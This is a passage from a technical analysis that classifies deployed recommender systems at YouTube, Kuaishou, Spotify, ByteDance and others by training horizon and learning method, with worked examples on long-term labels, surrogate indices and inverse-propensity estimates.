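For K = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 when a video's selection probability π is near zero, about 3.3 when π = 0.1 and about 0.08 when π = 0.3. Training therefore raises a good video's probability quickly until the video is likely to appear on the page, then leaves probability for other videos. In a second simulation, one item had a reward of 10, another 9 and the rest 1. The ordinary correction gave almost all the probability to the best item, while the top-2 version split it between the best two. Rawat reads the published chart as showing a split of roughly 0.6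 to 0.4. The derivation assumes that a user responds to at most one video on a page and that the other videos do not affect that video's return.

In live tests on YouTube, adding the off-policy weight made no statistically significant difference to viewing time but increased the number of videos viewed by 0.53 per cent. Adding the top-K correction then raised viewing time by 0.85 per cent and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16 per cent. Rawat notes that these gains can't be added together, because each new version became the baseline for the next test.

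Both versions in each test had the same reward function. The experiments measured the value of correcting for old data and for multi-video pages. None of them compared a long horizon with a short one, so the 0.85 per cent figure does not measure the benefit of full reinforcement learning over a myopic system.

The YouTube learner is full reinforcement learning because it credits earlier recommendations with rewards from later ones. But its documented horizon is 4 to 10 hours, much shorter than the time over which habits change. Google's search-ads group needed experiments lasting months to measure changes in people's willingness to click. If a YouTube recommendation today changes what someone wants to watch next month, it gets no direct credit for that later viewing.

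### Reinforcement learning with a one-step horizon

A reinforcement learning algorithm can also have a horizon of a single recommendation. *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, where it handled about a quarter of the requests in the main app and its Lite version. OneRec recommends a video by generating three code numbers that together identify it, much as a language model generates text. Its developers first train it to reproduce items from the older system's records, then improve it with a method adapted from language-model training.

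For a given user, OneRec generates a group of videos. A *reward model*, a separate network trained on recorded clicks, likes, viewing and other responses, gives each video a preference score rᵢ. Training compares each score with the rest of the group,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes videos with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. A further term limits how far the policy can move in one update.

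The objective contains no next state, later reward or discount factor. Suppose a reward model correctly scored the two items in the fresh-and-tired example. For a fresh viewer, a group of one A and one B would have scores of 10 and 8. Their mean is 9 and their standard deviation is 1, so A gets +1 and B gets −1. For a tired viewer, scores of 4 and 3 also give +1 and −1. Training would therefore favour A in both states and arrive at the policy worth 46, even though the reward model is perfectly accurate and the algorithm is commonly called reinforcement learning.

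Among the standard methods, OneRec most resembles a contextual bandit, because it learns a policy from the rewards of single actions. Unlike a bandit, which learns only from the user's response to the item it chose, OneRec uses a reward model to score every video in the group, whether or not the user ever sees it.

A reader could mistake several details in the technical report for evidence of a long horizon. The three code numbers form a sequence of decisions, but the sequence ends once it has identified one video. One of the predicted responses, "long view", means watching a substantial part of that video. In Kuaishou's A/B test of the finished system, seven-day retention rose by 0.05 per cent in the main app and 0.08 per cent in the Lite version when OneRec also used the reward model to select among its outputs, but the training objective does not include retention.

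*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes the source of the reward but keeps the one-step horizon. The model can now learn from how long people actually played each video. Because longer videos tend to get longer plays, it compares each play with the same user's earlier plays of videos of similar length. A play at least as long as 18 of 20 earlier ones scores 0.9. Training gives +1 to roughly the top quarter of each batch, −1 to any video the user explicitly disliked, and 0 to everything else.

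Kuaishou's developers also tried the reward model and a mixture of the two, but the version in their main A/B test used only these signals from real users. Compared with the first OneRec, it increased time spent by 0.467 per cent in the main app and 0.741 per cent in the Lite version, though the model's architecture had also changed. The developers acknowledge, among other limitations, that they use their own rules to connect immediate viewing with lasting value, and that the model does not yet optimise lasting value directly.

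*OneMall* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator in Kuaishou's shopping system that proposes products, short videos and live sales streams. The generator learns from the scores of the company's online ranking model, which predicts outcomes such as clicks and purchases. These scores could in principle be summed over a whole shopping session, so the source of the reward does not determine the horizon. The stated aim of generating items with higher click and purchase rates makes a one-step horizon likely, but an investigator should record this as an inference.

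One-step systems have their own failures. When OneRec's developers used predicted viewing as the only reward and generated 32 candidates per request, reinforcement learning raised the gain in watch time over the older system from 1.62 to 3.17 per cent, but it also widened the shortfall in videos viewed from 4.18 to 9.87 per cent. In another experiment, they attributed weak live results to slight reward hacking. The remedy in such cases is to change the reward. The developers lowered the scores of clipped and reposted viral videos once these exceeded a set share, which cut exposure to them by 9.59 per cent while watch time stayed stable.

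### Do these systems optimise long-term reward?

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reinforcement learning in two deployed recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, achieves consistency with the reward model, "i.e., the ranker", and does not optimise long-term reward.

OneRec's published objective supports this description. Its policy learns to generate what the reward model scores highly, and that model learned from users' responses to individual videos. Calling the reward model "the ranker" is slightly inaccurate, because Kuaishou's developers built a separate network to combine the predicted responses into one score. OneMall, which Matveev and colleagues do not name, fits the description more exactly. OneRec-V2 fits only half of it, because the version in the main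 A/B test did not optimise long-term reward but had no reward model to match.

Matveev and colleagues, mostly at the Russian technology company VK, propose an alternative with a longer horizon for recommending music. The state is the listener's history, and the action is the next track. The reward is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track the listener plays. A trajectory is an unbroken run of recommended tracks, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a like three tracks later adds 0.73 to the credit for the current track. Tracks that listeners find for themselves become part of the state, but the policy gets no credit for them.

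They also extend YouTube's off-policy weight, which keeps only the ratio for the current action. They multiply the ratios for up to ten successive actions, so the weight also accounts for how the new policy would have continued the session.

Matveev and colleagues trained and tested this method on a public dataset of five billion music interactions, with no live users. Their main estimate of average return per session combined recorded rewards, reweighted to suit the new policy, with predictions from a model of listener feedback. On this estimate, their method scored 0.631, compared with 0.618 for a supervised model trained on tracks that people liked or finished and 0.605 for one trained to predict the next track. When estimated from the feedback model alone, their method's score was almost the same as that of the model trained on liked or finished tracks, at 0.5395 and 0.5384.

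These results are encouraging but weak evidence that a long horizon helps. Matveev and colleagues acknowledge that offline evaluation cannot fully replace an A/B test. They also did not compare their method with the same learner at γ = 0, so some of the gain could come from how the reward weighs likes against listening rather than from the long horizon.

One of their experiments shows that a system can plan for later rewards even if its training ignored them. Before each recommendation, the system simulates several possible continuations of eight tracks, uses the feedback model to predict the listener's responses, and plays the first track of the continuation with the highest predicted return. With enough simulations, the supervised model, trained on liked and finished tracks without later rewards, slightly outscored the REINFORCE policy. The experiment used the same feedback model to choose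 the tracks and to score the results, so Matveev and colleagues do not claim that real listeners would benefit. An investigator who finds only myopic training should still check whether the system searches over future steps when it serves recommendations.

### Late labels and shared credit

Training can also use an outcome that arrives days after an action and still credit only that action. Suppose a shopper clicks on a recommended kettle on Monday and buys it on Thursday. The shop's engineers wait a week, label Monday's record "bought", and train a model to predict such labels. This label credits only Monday's recommendation, not anything the shop showed on Tuesday or Wednesday. The system is still a supervised ranker, or a contextual bandit if it also explores.

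Online purchases are easy to misread because they take several steps. The shopper sees a product, clicks on it and later pays, but the system takes only one action, which is showing the product. The shop's model may separately predict the probability of a click and the probability of a purchase if the shopper clicks. Multiplying the two gives the chance that showing the product leads to a sale.

Suppose the shop recommends a buying guide on Monday, a review on Tuesday and the kettle on Wednesday, and the shopper buys the kettle that evening for £100. With one step per day and γ = 0.9, the two methods assign credit differently.

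| Recommendation | Label for a sale of the item itself | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Buying guide | 0 | 81 |
| Review | 0 | 90 |
| Kettle | 100 | 100 |

Nobody buys the guide, so a learner trained on the labels gets no signal to show it. Training on returns can credit guides with later sales if shoppers who see them go on to spend more than similar shoppers who don't.

An investigator should ask whether a reward earned by Tuesday's recommendation can increase the credit for Monday's. The length of the delay doesn't separate the methods. The shop's late label covers a week and the return in YouTube's REINFORCE learner covers only 4 to 10 hours, yet the shop's learner is the myopic one.

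Crediting delayed outcomes is strong evidence of a horizon longer than one step, but it does not by itself establish full reinforcement learning. For example, an engineer could label each recommendation with the shopper's total spending over the following seven days. That label equals an undiscounted return with a seven-day window, and an ordinary regression model can learn to predict it. The classification then depends on how the system turns those predictions into actions, which is also why YouTube's Learned Ranking Function is difficult to classify.

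## Predicting long-term outcomes with supervised learning

A company can try to increase next month's viewing without reinforcement learning software. Its engineers can train an ordinary regression model on a *long-term label* (a training target that records an outcome well after the action) and rank videos by the prediction, just as the shop labels each recommendation with a week's spending. Such a system can favor videos that lead to less viewing tonight but more later.

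### Whose later choices the label contains

Let G be the sum of the rewards from one action to the end of the label's window. Training fits a function g(s, a) to G by minimising the squared error, as in other supervised rankers. For any state and action, the prediction with the smallest expected error is the average of G over all the occasions on which the two occur together. With enough data, g therefore approaches

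Q^β(s, a) = E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … | start in s, take a, then follow β],

where β is the logging policy. The condition "then follow β" is easy to overlook. As with the returns in YouTube's REINFORCE learner, the later rewards reflect what the old system showed next.

Ranking by Q^β still improves on β. In any state, the value of following β is the average of Q^β over the actions that β takes, and the highest Q^β can't be lower than that average. So a policy that picks the action with the highest Q^β once and then returns to β does at least as well as β. The same argument applies at every later step, so a policy that always picks the action with the highest Q^β does at least as well as β from every state. In reinforcement learning, this is one step of *policy improvement*. The guarantee is exact if the label covers all later rewards, and approximate if it covers a fixed window such as a month.

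The guarantee also requires accurate estimates. The logs must contain some examples of each action in each kind of state, and no unrecorded factor may affect both the action and the outcome. Suppose the old system showed documentaries mostly to people on holiday, but the state doesn't record holidays. The regression will then attribute to documentaries the extra viewing that people do because they are off work.

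### A sequel that the logs rarely show

Suppose an app makes two recommendations each evening. If it shows item A first, the viewer watches A for 10 minutes and the second item for 4, whatever that item is. If it shows item I, the first instalment of a series, first, the viewer watches I for 5 minutes and the second item for 15 if it is the sequel or 6 otherwise. In the logs, the old policy followed I with the sequel only 10 per cent of the time.

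The average label for A is 10 + 4 = 14. The average label for I is 5 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 15 = 11.9. The ranker picks A, although showing I and then the sequel would bring 20 minutes.

The regression's estimate of 11.9 minutes for I is correct when the old policy chooses the second item. A million more records from the same policy would not change it.

Retraining on new records fixes this. The same regression scores items for the second slot, and after I it gives the sequel 15 and an ordinary item 6, so the new ranker will show the sequel whenever I has come first. If the app still starts a few evenings with I as exploration, the next logs will contain I followed by the sequel, and a ranker retrained on them will choose I for the first slot.

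| Training round | What followed item I in the logs | Label for A | Label for I | First item chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The sequel 10% of the time | 14 | 11.9 | A |
| Second | The sequel every time | 14 | 20 | I |

The label for I is 11 + 9p, where p is the share of records in which the sequel follows, so it exceeds the label for A once p is above one third. If engineers add new records to the old file instead of replacing it, the ranker switches from A to I once new records make up about 26 per cent of the records for I. Without exploration the ranker never switches, because it starts every evening with A, so no new records of I arrive and the label for I stays at 11.9.

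*Policy iteration*, a standard method for solving a Markov decision process, estimates the value of each action under the current policy, switches to the actions with the highest values, and repeats. Retraining on long-term labels with exploration approximates policy iteration. It isn't exact because the regression is imperfect, the logs may mix several policies, and exploration affects the labels. For example, if the app replaces the sequel with an ordinary item 5 per cent of the time, the label for I settles at 19.55 rather than 20.

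Bootstrapping would have found the better evening in the original logs, because its target for I uses the best next action (5 + 15 = 20), however rarely the old policy took it. A single round of regression and a bootstrapping learner can therefore produce different results from the same data, even with the same horizon.

### Spotify's podcast recommendations

Spotify has published a detailed account of a recommender that uses a long-term label. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how it recommends podcasts that a listener has never tried. The older system ranked shows by the probability that the listener would play them straight away. The newer one also considers what happens next:

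score = P(listen) × (1 + stickiness),

where *stickiness* is the number of days on which the person is likely to return to the show in roughly the next two months. To estimate it, the team takes people who discovered a show more than 60 days ago and counts the days on which they came back. A least-squares regression then predicts that count from each person's tastes.

Suppose one show has a 10 per cent chance of a listen and an expected 2 return days, while another has a 6 per cent chance and an expected 9 return days. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.6, so the second show ranks higher even though fewer people would try it.

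The label counts only returns to the recommended show, not all listening on Spotify. Maystre and colleagues explain that the effect of one recommendation on a person's total listening is too small to detect among everything else that affects it. They compare detecting it to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. Their offline experiments suggest that the narrower approach can reduce the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. But this requires assuming that recommending one show doesn't affect future listening to the others, and they concede that such indirect effects probably exist.

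Two experiments tested the method. In the first, each user in 12 markets received one recommendation on the home screen. For 63 per cent of users, the competing methods did not all choose the same show. Among these users, the long-term score raised the time spent on the recommended show over 60 days by 81 per cent, although fewer people tried the show. The second experiment ran for nine weeks and changed a whole row of recommendations, which raised total podcast listening in the eighth week by 1.7 per cent. The 1.7 per cent figure is the better guide to the effect on the app, because the 81 per cent covers only the recommended show.

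Maystre and colleagues describe their method as one policy improvement step for one part of Spotify's recommender. They note that repeating the step for each part would in theory reach the optimal policy, but they made only one update. Their labels therefore have the same limitation as in the sequel example. A show may become a habit only if Spotify keeps reminding the listener of it. If the old system rarely did so, the show's stickiness will be low even if a better system could have made it a favourite.

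A 60-day label also takes 60 days to collect, so a show released last week has none yet. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), also from Spotify, describes a bandit that explores to find podcasts that lead to long-term engagement. It learns from each person's listening data as the data arrives, instead of waiting for the full outcome.

### Proxies and the surrogate index

Many companies avoid waiting for a long-term outcome by using a *proxy*, a short-term outcome that stands in for it. Maystre and colleagues mention a large video service that trained its recommender on five proxies, including repeated viewing and the variety of what people watched, and improved some longer-term outcomes.

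Engineers can choose a proxy by judgement or fit one to data. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, take the second approach and combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction,

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

where S stands for the short-term outcomes, X for what was known about the person beforehand, and Y for the long-term outcome. An analyst fits μ on older data that include Y, then applies it to a new experiment in which only S has arrived. Athey and colleagues used data from a job-training experiment in California to show that employment in the first six quarters could stand in for nine years of results. The standard error of the estimated effect was 35 per cent smaller than with the long-term data.

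*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives the three conditions under which the method correctly estimates the long-term effect. In a video app, they would be as follows.

- **Unconfoundedness:** the choice of who sees which version is as good as random, given X.
- **Surrogacy:** once S and X are known, the version a person saw gives no further information about Y.
- **Comparability:** the same S and X predict the same Y in the older data and in the new experiment.

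Surrogacy makes a proxy valid, but it is hard to satisfy because the short-term outcomes must capture the whole long-term effect. If S is only tonight's viewing time, the index counts an absorbing but annoying clip as a gain for next month, because S does not measure annoyance. Adding a satisfaction survey to S would help if people's answers reflected the annoyance.

A hidden cause of both S and Y can also bias the index. Suppose people with plenty of free time watch 60 minutes this week and 240 next month, while busy people watch 20 and 80. In a regression on this group, each extra minute this week goes with four extra next month. If a new feature adds 5 minutes to everyone's week, the index predicts 20 more next month, even though the feature gives nobody more free time.

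The surrogate index is closely related to the value functions of reinforcement learning. Maystre and colleagues point out that the surrogacy condition resembles the Markov property. The short-term outcomes act as the next state, and the index estimates the return from there, much like V(s′). If engineers train a system on each action's immediate reward plus such an index, the action gets credit for estimated later rewards. If they instead use a proxy such as likes only because it seems like a good sign, the training target includes no estimate of later rewards and the system remains myopic.

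The index also depends on the logging policy. In the sequel example, an index fitted to the old logs predicts 6.9 more minutes for a viewer who has just watched I. Once the ranker always recommends the sequel after I, the correct prediction is 15 minutes. Comparability fails because the new policy has changed what usually follows the same short-term outcome.

A fitted index can still be better than a crude proxy such as short-term revenue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways to choose which newspaper subscribers to offer a discount. After the first month, the index's estimates of the discount's effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. A policy trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

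### How often short-term measures mislead

Netflix's published evidence supports relying on short-term measures, but it concerns A/B tests, not the training of a recommender. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. The experts generally agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, the short-term version of the same measure.

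Agreement about whether to launch is easier to achieve than an accurate prediction of an effect's size, and two months is short for a long-term outcome. The evidence is also selective, because companies tend to stop experiments with very large effects early and keep only some of the others running.

The exceptions matter most when someone blames a feed for harm. According to Sigerson and colleagues, short-term and long-term effects more often go in opposite directions when a change affects content quality, pushes monetisation very hard in games, or alters prices. Facebook once removed some quality signals from the feeds of a random group of users, and the largest effects came from removing the signals against clickbait and low-quality pages full of ads. After one month the group saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years its members were less active than other users. YouTube saw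 the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. In both cases, a ranker trained on the first few weeks of data would have predicted the long-term effect wrongly.

Training on a proxy is also riskier than using one to judge an experiment. One expert gave the example of a company whose past experiments show that people who return after 7 days are more likely to be active after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification on day 7, which would bring more people back that day without creating the habit that made their return a useful predictor. An A/B test compares a few versions that people designed, but a ranker trained on the proxy selects from thousands of items those that raise it. Netflix's 95 per cent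 therefore can't be applied to a system that optimises the proxy directly.

*PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar objection to training recommenders on short-term signals. It trains a reward model on comparisons between pairs of user histories, such as one where a user becomes more active and one where a user drifts away. A second learner then uses bootstrapping to choose recommendations that lead to more predicted reward. The reward model is supervised, but the system as a whole is full reinforcement learning. An investigator who finds a supervised model should therefore check how the rest of the system uses its output.

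### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube system that uses regression to predict long-term outcomes and keeps retraining on the results. The system is a *fusion layer*, which combines several predictions, such as clicks and watch time, into one ranking score. YouTube previously combined them with a hand-designed formula whose settings engineers tuned through automated search.

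The Learned Ranking Function (LRF) uses an explicit Markov decision process. The state consists of the user and the candidate videos, and the action is the order in which to show them. The reward measures the user's satisfaction with the videos watched. For each page of recommendations, training computes a total, G, by adding up the discounted rewards from that page and later ones, including rewards the user generates elsewhere on YouTube.

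Training has three main parts:

1. On pages that users left without clicking, a network learns to predict G from the user's state. Its output, R_abd(u), is the value to expect if user u abandons the page.
2. On pages where users clicked, another network learns how much more value follows a click on video v. It does so by minimising (R_lift(u, v) + R_abd(u) − G)².
3. Two further networks learn the probability that a user looking at a video will click on it (p_clk) or abandon the page (p_abd).

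The first two parts are ordinary squared-error regression. If people who abandon a page later generate 22 units of satisfaction and those who click on a certain video later generate 30, that video's *lift* is the difference, 8.

The LRF assumes that people look down the list from the top and, at each video, click, leave or move on to the next. Wu and colleagues prove that, under this model, the best order ranks the videos by

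p_clk / (p_clk + p_abd) × R_lift.

For example, suppose video X has a click probability of 0.2, an abandonment probability of 0.2 and a lift of 10, while video Y has 0.1, 0.02 and 8. Ranking by click probability times lift puts X first (2 versus 0.8). The LRF's formula puts Y first (6.7 versus 5) because fewer people leave when they see it. Showing Y and then X has an expected lift of 0.1 × 8 + 0.88 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.56, compared with 2.48 for the reverse order.

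The networks have roughly 10,000 parameters, which is tiny for a modern recommender. They train continuously on user trajectories from the past few days. The system also explores by moving a random candidate to the top of the page with a small probability. Each version of the LRF trains on data gathered under its own rankings, from a small share of traffic such as 1 per cent. YouTube first launched the system on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed.

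Wu and colleagues report these live results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, for a measure of long-term user satisfaction.

| Change | Compared with | Effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| First LRF, ranking by click probability times lift | The older formula | +0.21% (0.04 to 0.38) |
| Adding the model of clicking and leaving | The first LRF | +0.66% (0.60 to 0.72) |
| Setting the value of abandonment to zero | The full LRF | −0.46% (0.43 to 0.49) |
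| Predicting the values of clicking and abandoning separately | The full LRF | −0.12% (0.06 to 0.18) |

The first two rows describe launches, and the last two describe *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace part of a system to see what it contributes. The initial gain was small, and its interval comes close to zero. The larger gain came from a better model of how people read a list. None of the tests isolated the benefit of a longer horizon, which was also true of the tests of YouTube's REINFORCE learner.

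Another launch changed how the system combined secondary goals with the main reward. Engineers had used fixed weights, and the balance shifted whenever they changed the model. The newer version adjusts the weights automatically by checking its scores against users' immediate responses to the randomly promoted videos. The same change to the model's architecture moved a secondary measure by 13.15 per cent before this launch and by only 1.46 per cent afterwards.

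Wu and colleagues don't publish the discount factor, but the abandonment ablation also gives a clue about the horizon. A person who leaves a page without clicking has watched nothing from it, so the value of abandonment must come almost entirely from later steps. Removing that value lowered satisfaction by 0.46 per cent, even though the part generated by recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2 per cent. With a discount factor close to zero, the value would already have been close to zero and removing it would have changed little, so later rewards seem to have a real effect on the LRF's training. How far ahead they reach is less clear, but the use of trajectories from the past few days suggests a limit of days, not months.

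### Is the Learned Ranking Function reinforcement learning?

There is a good case for calling the LRF a supervised ranker. Its networks learn by predicting recorded outcomes, and a fixed formula turns their predictions into an order. On its own, one night's training job looks like ordinary supervised learning, with a data file, a label and a squared error. The system doesn't use bootstrapping or the REINFORCE update of YouTube's candidate generator. Wu and colleagues defer off-policy training and temporal-difference learning, a family of methods based on bootstrapping, to future work.

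Wu and colleagues nevertheless call the method on-policy reinforcement learning, which means that the system learns from data gathered by the policy it is improving. They also call it a *Monte Carlo* method, the standard name for one that trains on sums of recorded rewards. A method can be reinforcement learning without bootstrapping. Rawat, for example, counts BCOOLER, a cooling controller tested in two commercial buildings, as reinforcement learning, although it too learns from recorded sums and retrains every day on the data it has collected.

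The delayed-credit test rules out classifying the LRF as a contextual bandit or a supervised ranker with a one-step target, because later rewards count towards an earlier ranking. But the test also rules out both labels for a regression model that engineers train once on long-term labels and never update. That model makes a single policy improvement step, and it always predicts outcomes as if the old policy will choose what comes next.

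The classification therefore depends on how the system gathers its data and how often it retrains. The LRF ranks videos, explores, records what follows and trains on the results, so its labels come to reflect its own later choices. It could learn the value of showing I before the sequel, which a single round of regression on the old logs would miss. The LRF is therefore full reinforcement learning carried out through supervised regression. If YouTube froze the model after one round of training, or trained it only on another system's logs, "supervised ranking with a long-term label" would be the better description, even with the same networks and loss function.

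Spotify's podcast recommender is best classified as supervised ranking with a long-term label rather than full reinforcement learning. Maystre and colleagues use reinforcement learning terms accurately, but they document one improvement to an existing policy, not a repeated cycle. The classification should change if evidence shows that Spotify regularly re-estimates stickiness from listening that its newer recommendations produced.

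## How the data are gathered and how often the system retrains

Repeated retraining affected the classification of YouTube's Learned Ranking Function only because that system's labels include later rewards. Retraining a model of immediate clicks on the same schedule would just keep it up to date. An investigator who knows how often a system retrains therefore still has to find out what it trains on and where the data come from.

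Operators make three separate choices about data.

| Choice | Options | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Frozen, in batches, or as a continuous stream | How quickly the system follows new data |
| Exploration | Present or absent | Whether the data cover actions that the policy doesn't favour |
| Propensity logging | Present or absent | Whether engineers can correct the data for the old policy's habits |

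A *propensity* is the recorded probability with which the logging policy took an action. Operators can combine any way of gathering data with any retraining schedule. For example, a bandit may update once a night, and a ranker that never explores may update every minute. Liu and Li recommend constantly retraining a bandit when its rewards drift slowly, and engineers retrain supervised rankers for the same reason.

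### Monolith: constant updates without reinforcement learning

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervised ranker at ByteDance that continues training after launch. When a user clicks on or likes an item, the system combines that action with the information it had when it recommended the item to form a training example. The model can learn from this example immediately instead of waiting for the next batch.

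Monolith has two groups of parameters. The *sparse* parameters are lists of numbers that describe individual users, videos and other items, and the live system receives the changed ones at intervals of minutes. The *dense* parameters are the neural network's shared weights, which change more slowly, so the live system receives them once a day. Earlier in 2022, Gilbert and colleagues wrote that companies could retrain large models daily at most, but Monolith had already partly overcome this limit.

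Liu and colleagues describe a production recommender that learns ordinary prediction, with each of several parts of the network predicting one type of user behaviour. They don't mention a return, a discount factor, exploration or propensities.

Two details of Monolith could mislead an investigator. A purchase may come days after a recommendation, so Monolith stores the original information on disk until the purchase arrives. This gives one item a late label and does not share credit among several recommendations. Monolith also trains on only a sample of the items that users ignored, and adjusts its predictions to compensate. The adjustment resembles the correction for a logging policy, but it accounts for records that the engineers left out, not for items that the old system rarely showed.

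In a seven-day live test on an ads model, online training beat batch training by 14 to 18 per cent each day on AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The gain was much smaller on a public dataset of ad clicks. AUC was 79.80 per cent with updates about every 30 minutes and 79.66 with updates every five hours, compared with about 79.4 for a model that stopped learning. Both experiments measured prediction accuracy, and improving a click model's accuracy does not make it take later rewards into account.

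Monolith is therefore supervised ranking with online training, although the claim by Liu and colleagues that their model can "interactively adapt itself according to a user's feedback in realtime" could suggest otherwise. They report its use in a ByteDance product called BytePlus Recommend and do not name TikTok, so their paper isn't direct evidence about TikTok's feed.

### A frozen policy that plans ahead

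Conversely, a policy that never updates can still come from full reinforcement learning. In the app with fresh and tired viewers, item A is more absorbing but leaves people tired, while item B leaves them fresh. Suppose the engineers have old records of both items being shown to both kinds of viewer. They run the bootstrapping learner on these records with γ = 0.9 until its estimates settle, and it learns to show B to everyone. They then deploy that policy and never retrain it.

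The live app doesn't learn, explore or log propensities. It still shows B to a tired viewer, who watches for 3 minutes, when the same viewer would watch A for 4. It does this because training credited B with the extra viewing that follows once the person is rested. A ranker that predicted only tonight's minutes would show A, even if it updated as often as Monolith.

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data instead of by trial and error on live users. Gilbert and colleagues think companies will probably begin with it because it is less risky. They also think a policy trained this way is less prone to reward hacking, because it can't experiment, but more exposed to changes in the world after its data were recorded. Matveev and colleagues trained their music recommender offline.

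This policy still counts as reinforcement learning after it is frozen, because a bootstrapping learner can plan a sequence without gathering new data. The Learned Ranking Function, by contrast, would have been classified differently if it had been frozen after one round. It is accurate to describe this policy as produced by reinforcement learning but no longer learning.

### What marks a deployed bandit

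The clearest signs of a deployed bandit are that it makes some choices at random, records their propensities and uses them to correct later estimates. Many recommenders do none of these things. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) points out that popular neural designs include no exploration, so they may get stuck with a poor policy.

Yahoo's news recommendations are a well-known early example of a bandit. Li says in his lecture that he and his colleagues applied the LinUCB algorithm to them in 2010. LinUCB estimates the reward of each action with a linear model, adds a bonus that is larger where the estimate is less certain, and picks the action with the highest total. Microsoft later offered contextual bandits to other developers through its Decision Service, and by 2023, according to Li, both Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms had commercial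 tools for them.

LinUCB explores, but its standard form does so without randomness. Given what it has learned so far, the action it picks has a propensity of 1 and every other action has a propensity of 0. Its logs therefore can't show how a policy that preferred a different action in the same situation would have performed.

*Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes a LinUCB bandit that orders the rows of suggestions on a shop's product page. In a live test of almost two weeks against a fixed arrangement, it raised the click rate on the website by 4.9 per cent and the rate of completed orders by 2.8 per cent. Its developers used a live test because they argue that comparing bandit algorithms offline is "inherently infeasible". That is fair for logs without randomisation, but too strong as a general claim.

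*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a bandit that also uses LinUCB, to choose among five push messages, but makes 10 per cent of its choices uniformly at random. If the random choice can be any of the five, the message LinUCB scores highest has a propensity of 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92 and each of the others has 0.02. The developers used the random share of the data to compare several possible rewards for training the bandit, which they could not have done with logs from LinUCB alone.

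### An inverse-propensity estimate from ten records

Suppose an app sends each user one of two messages, A or B. Its logging policy sends A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The reward is 1 if the user taps the message and 0 otherwise. The engineers have ten records and want to know how well a new policy would do if it sent A every morning and B every evening.

| Time | Message sent | Propensity | Records | Taps | Would the new policy send it? | Taps ÷ propensity, if yes |
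|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | A | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | Yes | 2.5 |
| Morning | B | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Evening | A | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Evening | B | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 5 |

The *inverse-propensity estimate* is the sum of the last column divided by the number of records, or 7.5/10 = 0.75 taps per message. The old policy averaged 4/10 = 0.4.

A simpler method would average the taps over only the five records in which the new policy agrees with the old one, giving 3/5 = 0.6. This is too low because four of those five records come from the morning, when half the users tapped, but mornings make up only half of the traffic. Dividing by the propensity corrects this by giving each evening record of B more weight, to account for the evenings on which the old policy sent A.

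Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, give the general formula,

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / β(aᵢ | sᵢ)] rᵢ,

where π is the new policy, β is the logging policy and n is the number of records. The ratio is the same off-policy weight that YouTube's REINFORCE learner uses. On average the estimate is correct if β sometimes takes every action that π might take. If the old policy had never sent B in the evening, no weighting could have recovered its value.

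Small propensities make the estimate noisy. In the example, one record supplies 5 of the 7.5 points, and if that user had not tapped, the estimate would have been 0.25. In the bandit with five push messages, a record of a rarely chosen message could have a weight of 50. According to Gupta and colleagues, a common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which usually reduces the noise but adds a small bias.

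Propensities are good evidence that a system learns from its own choices, but they don't separate a bandit from full reinforcement learning. YouTube's REINFORCE learner, for example, estimates propensities and also credits actions with later rewards. An investigator who finds propensities can tell the two apart by checking whether the training target includes rewards from later steps. Missing propensities don't rule out a bandit, because a system running plain LinUCB has no useful ones to record.

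### What retraining adds

Frequent retraining doesn't show which method a system uses, but it does create a feedback loop. The model's choices influence what people do, and their behaviour becomes the next model's training data. This loop approximates policy iteration when the labels are long-term and the system explores, but not when the labels are ordinary.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse predictions that change the outcomes they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when an operator deploys a model with parameters θ. Retraining then means repeatedly choosing

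θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each model is tested on the data it would produce.

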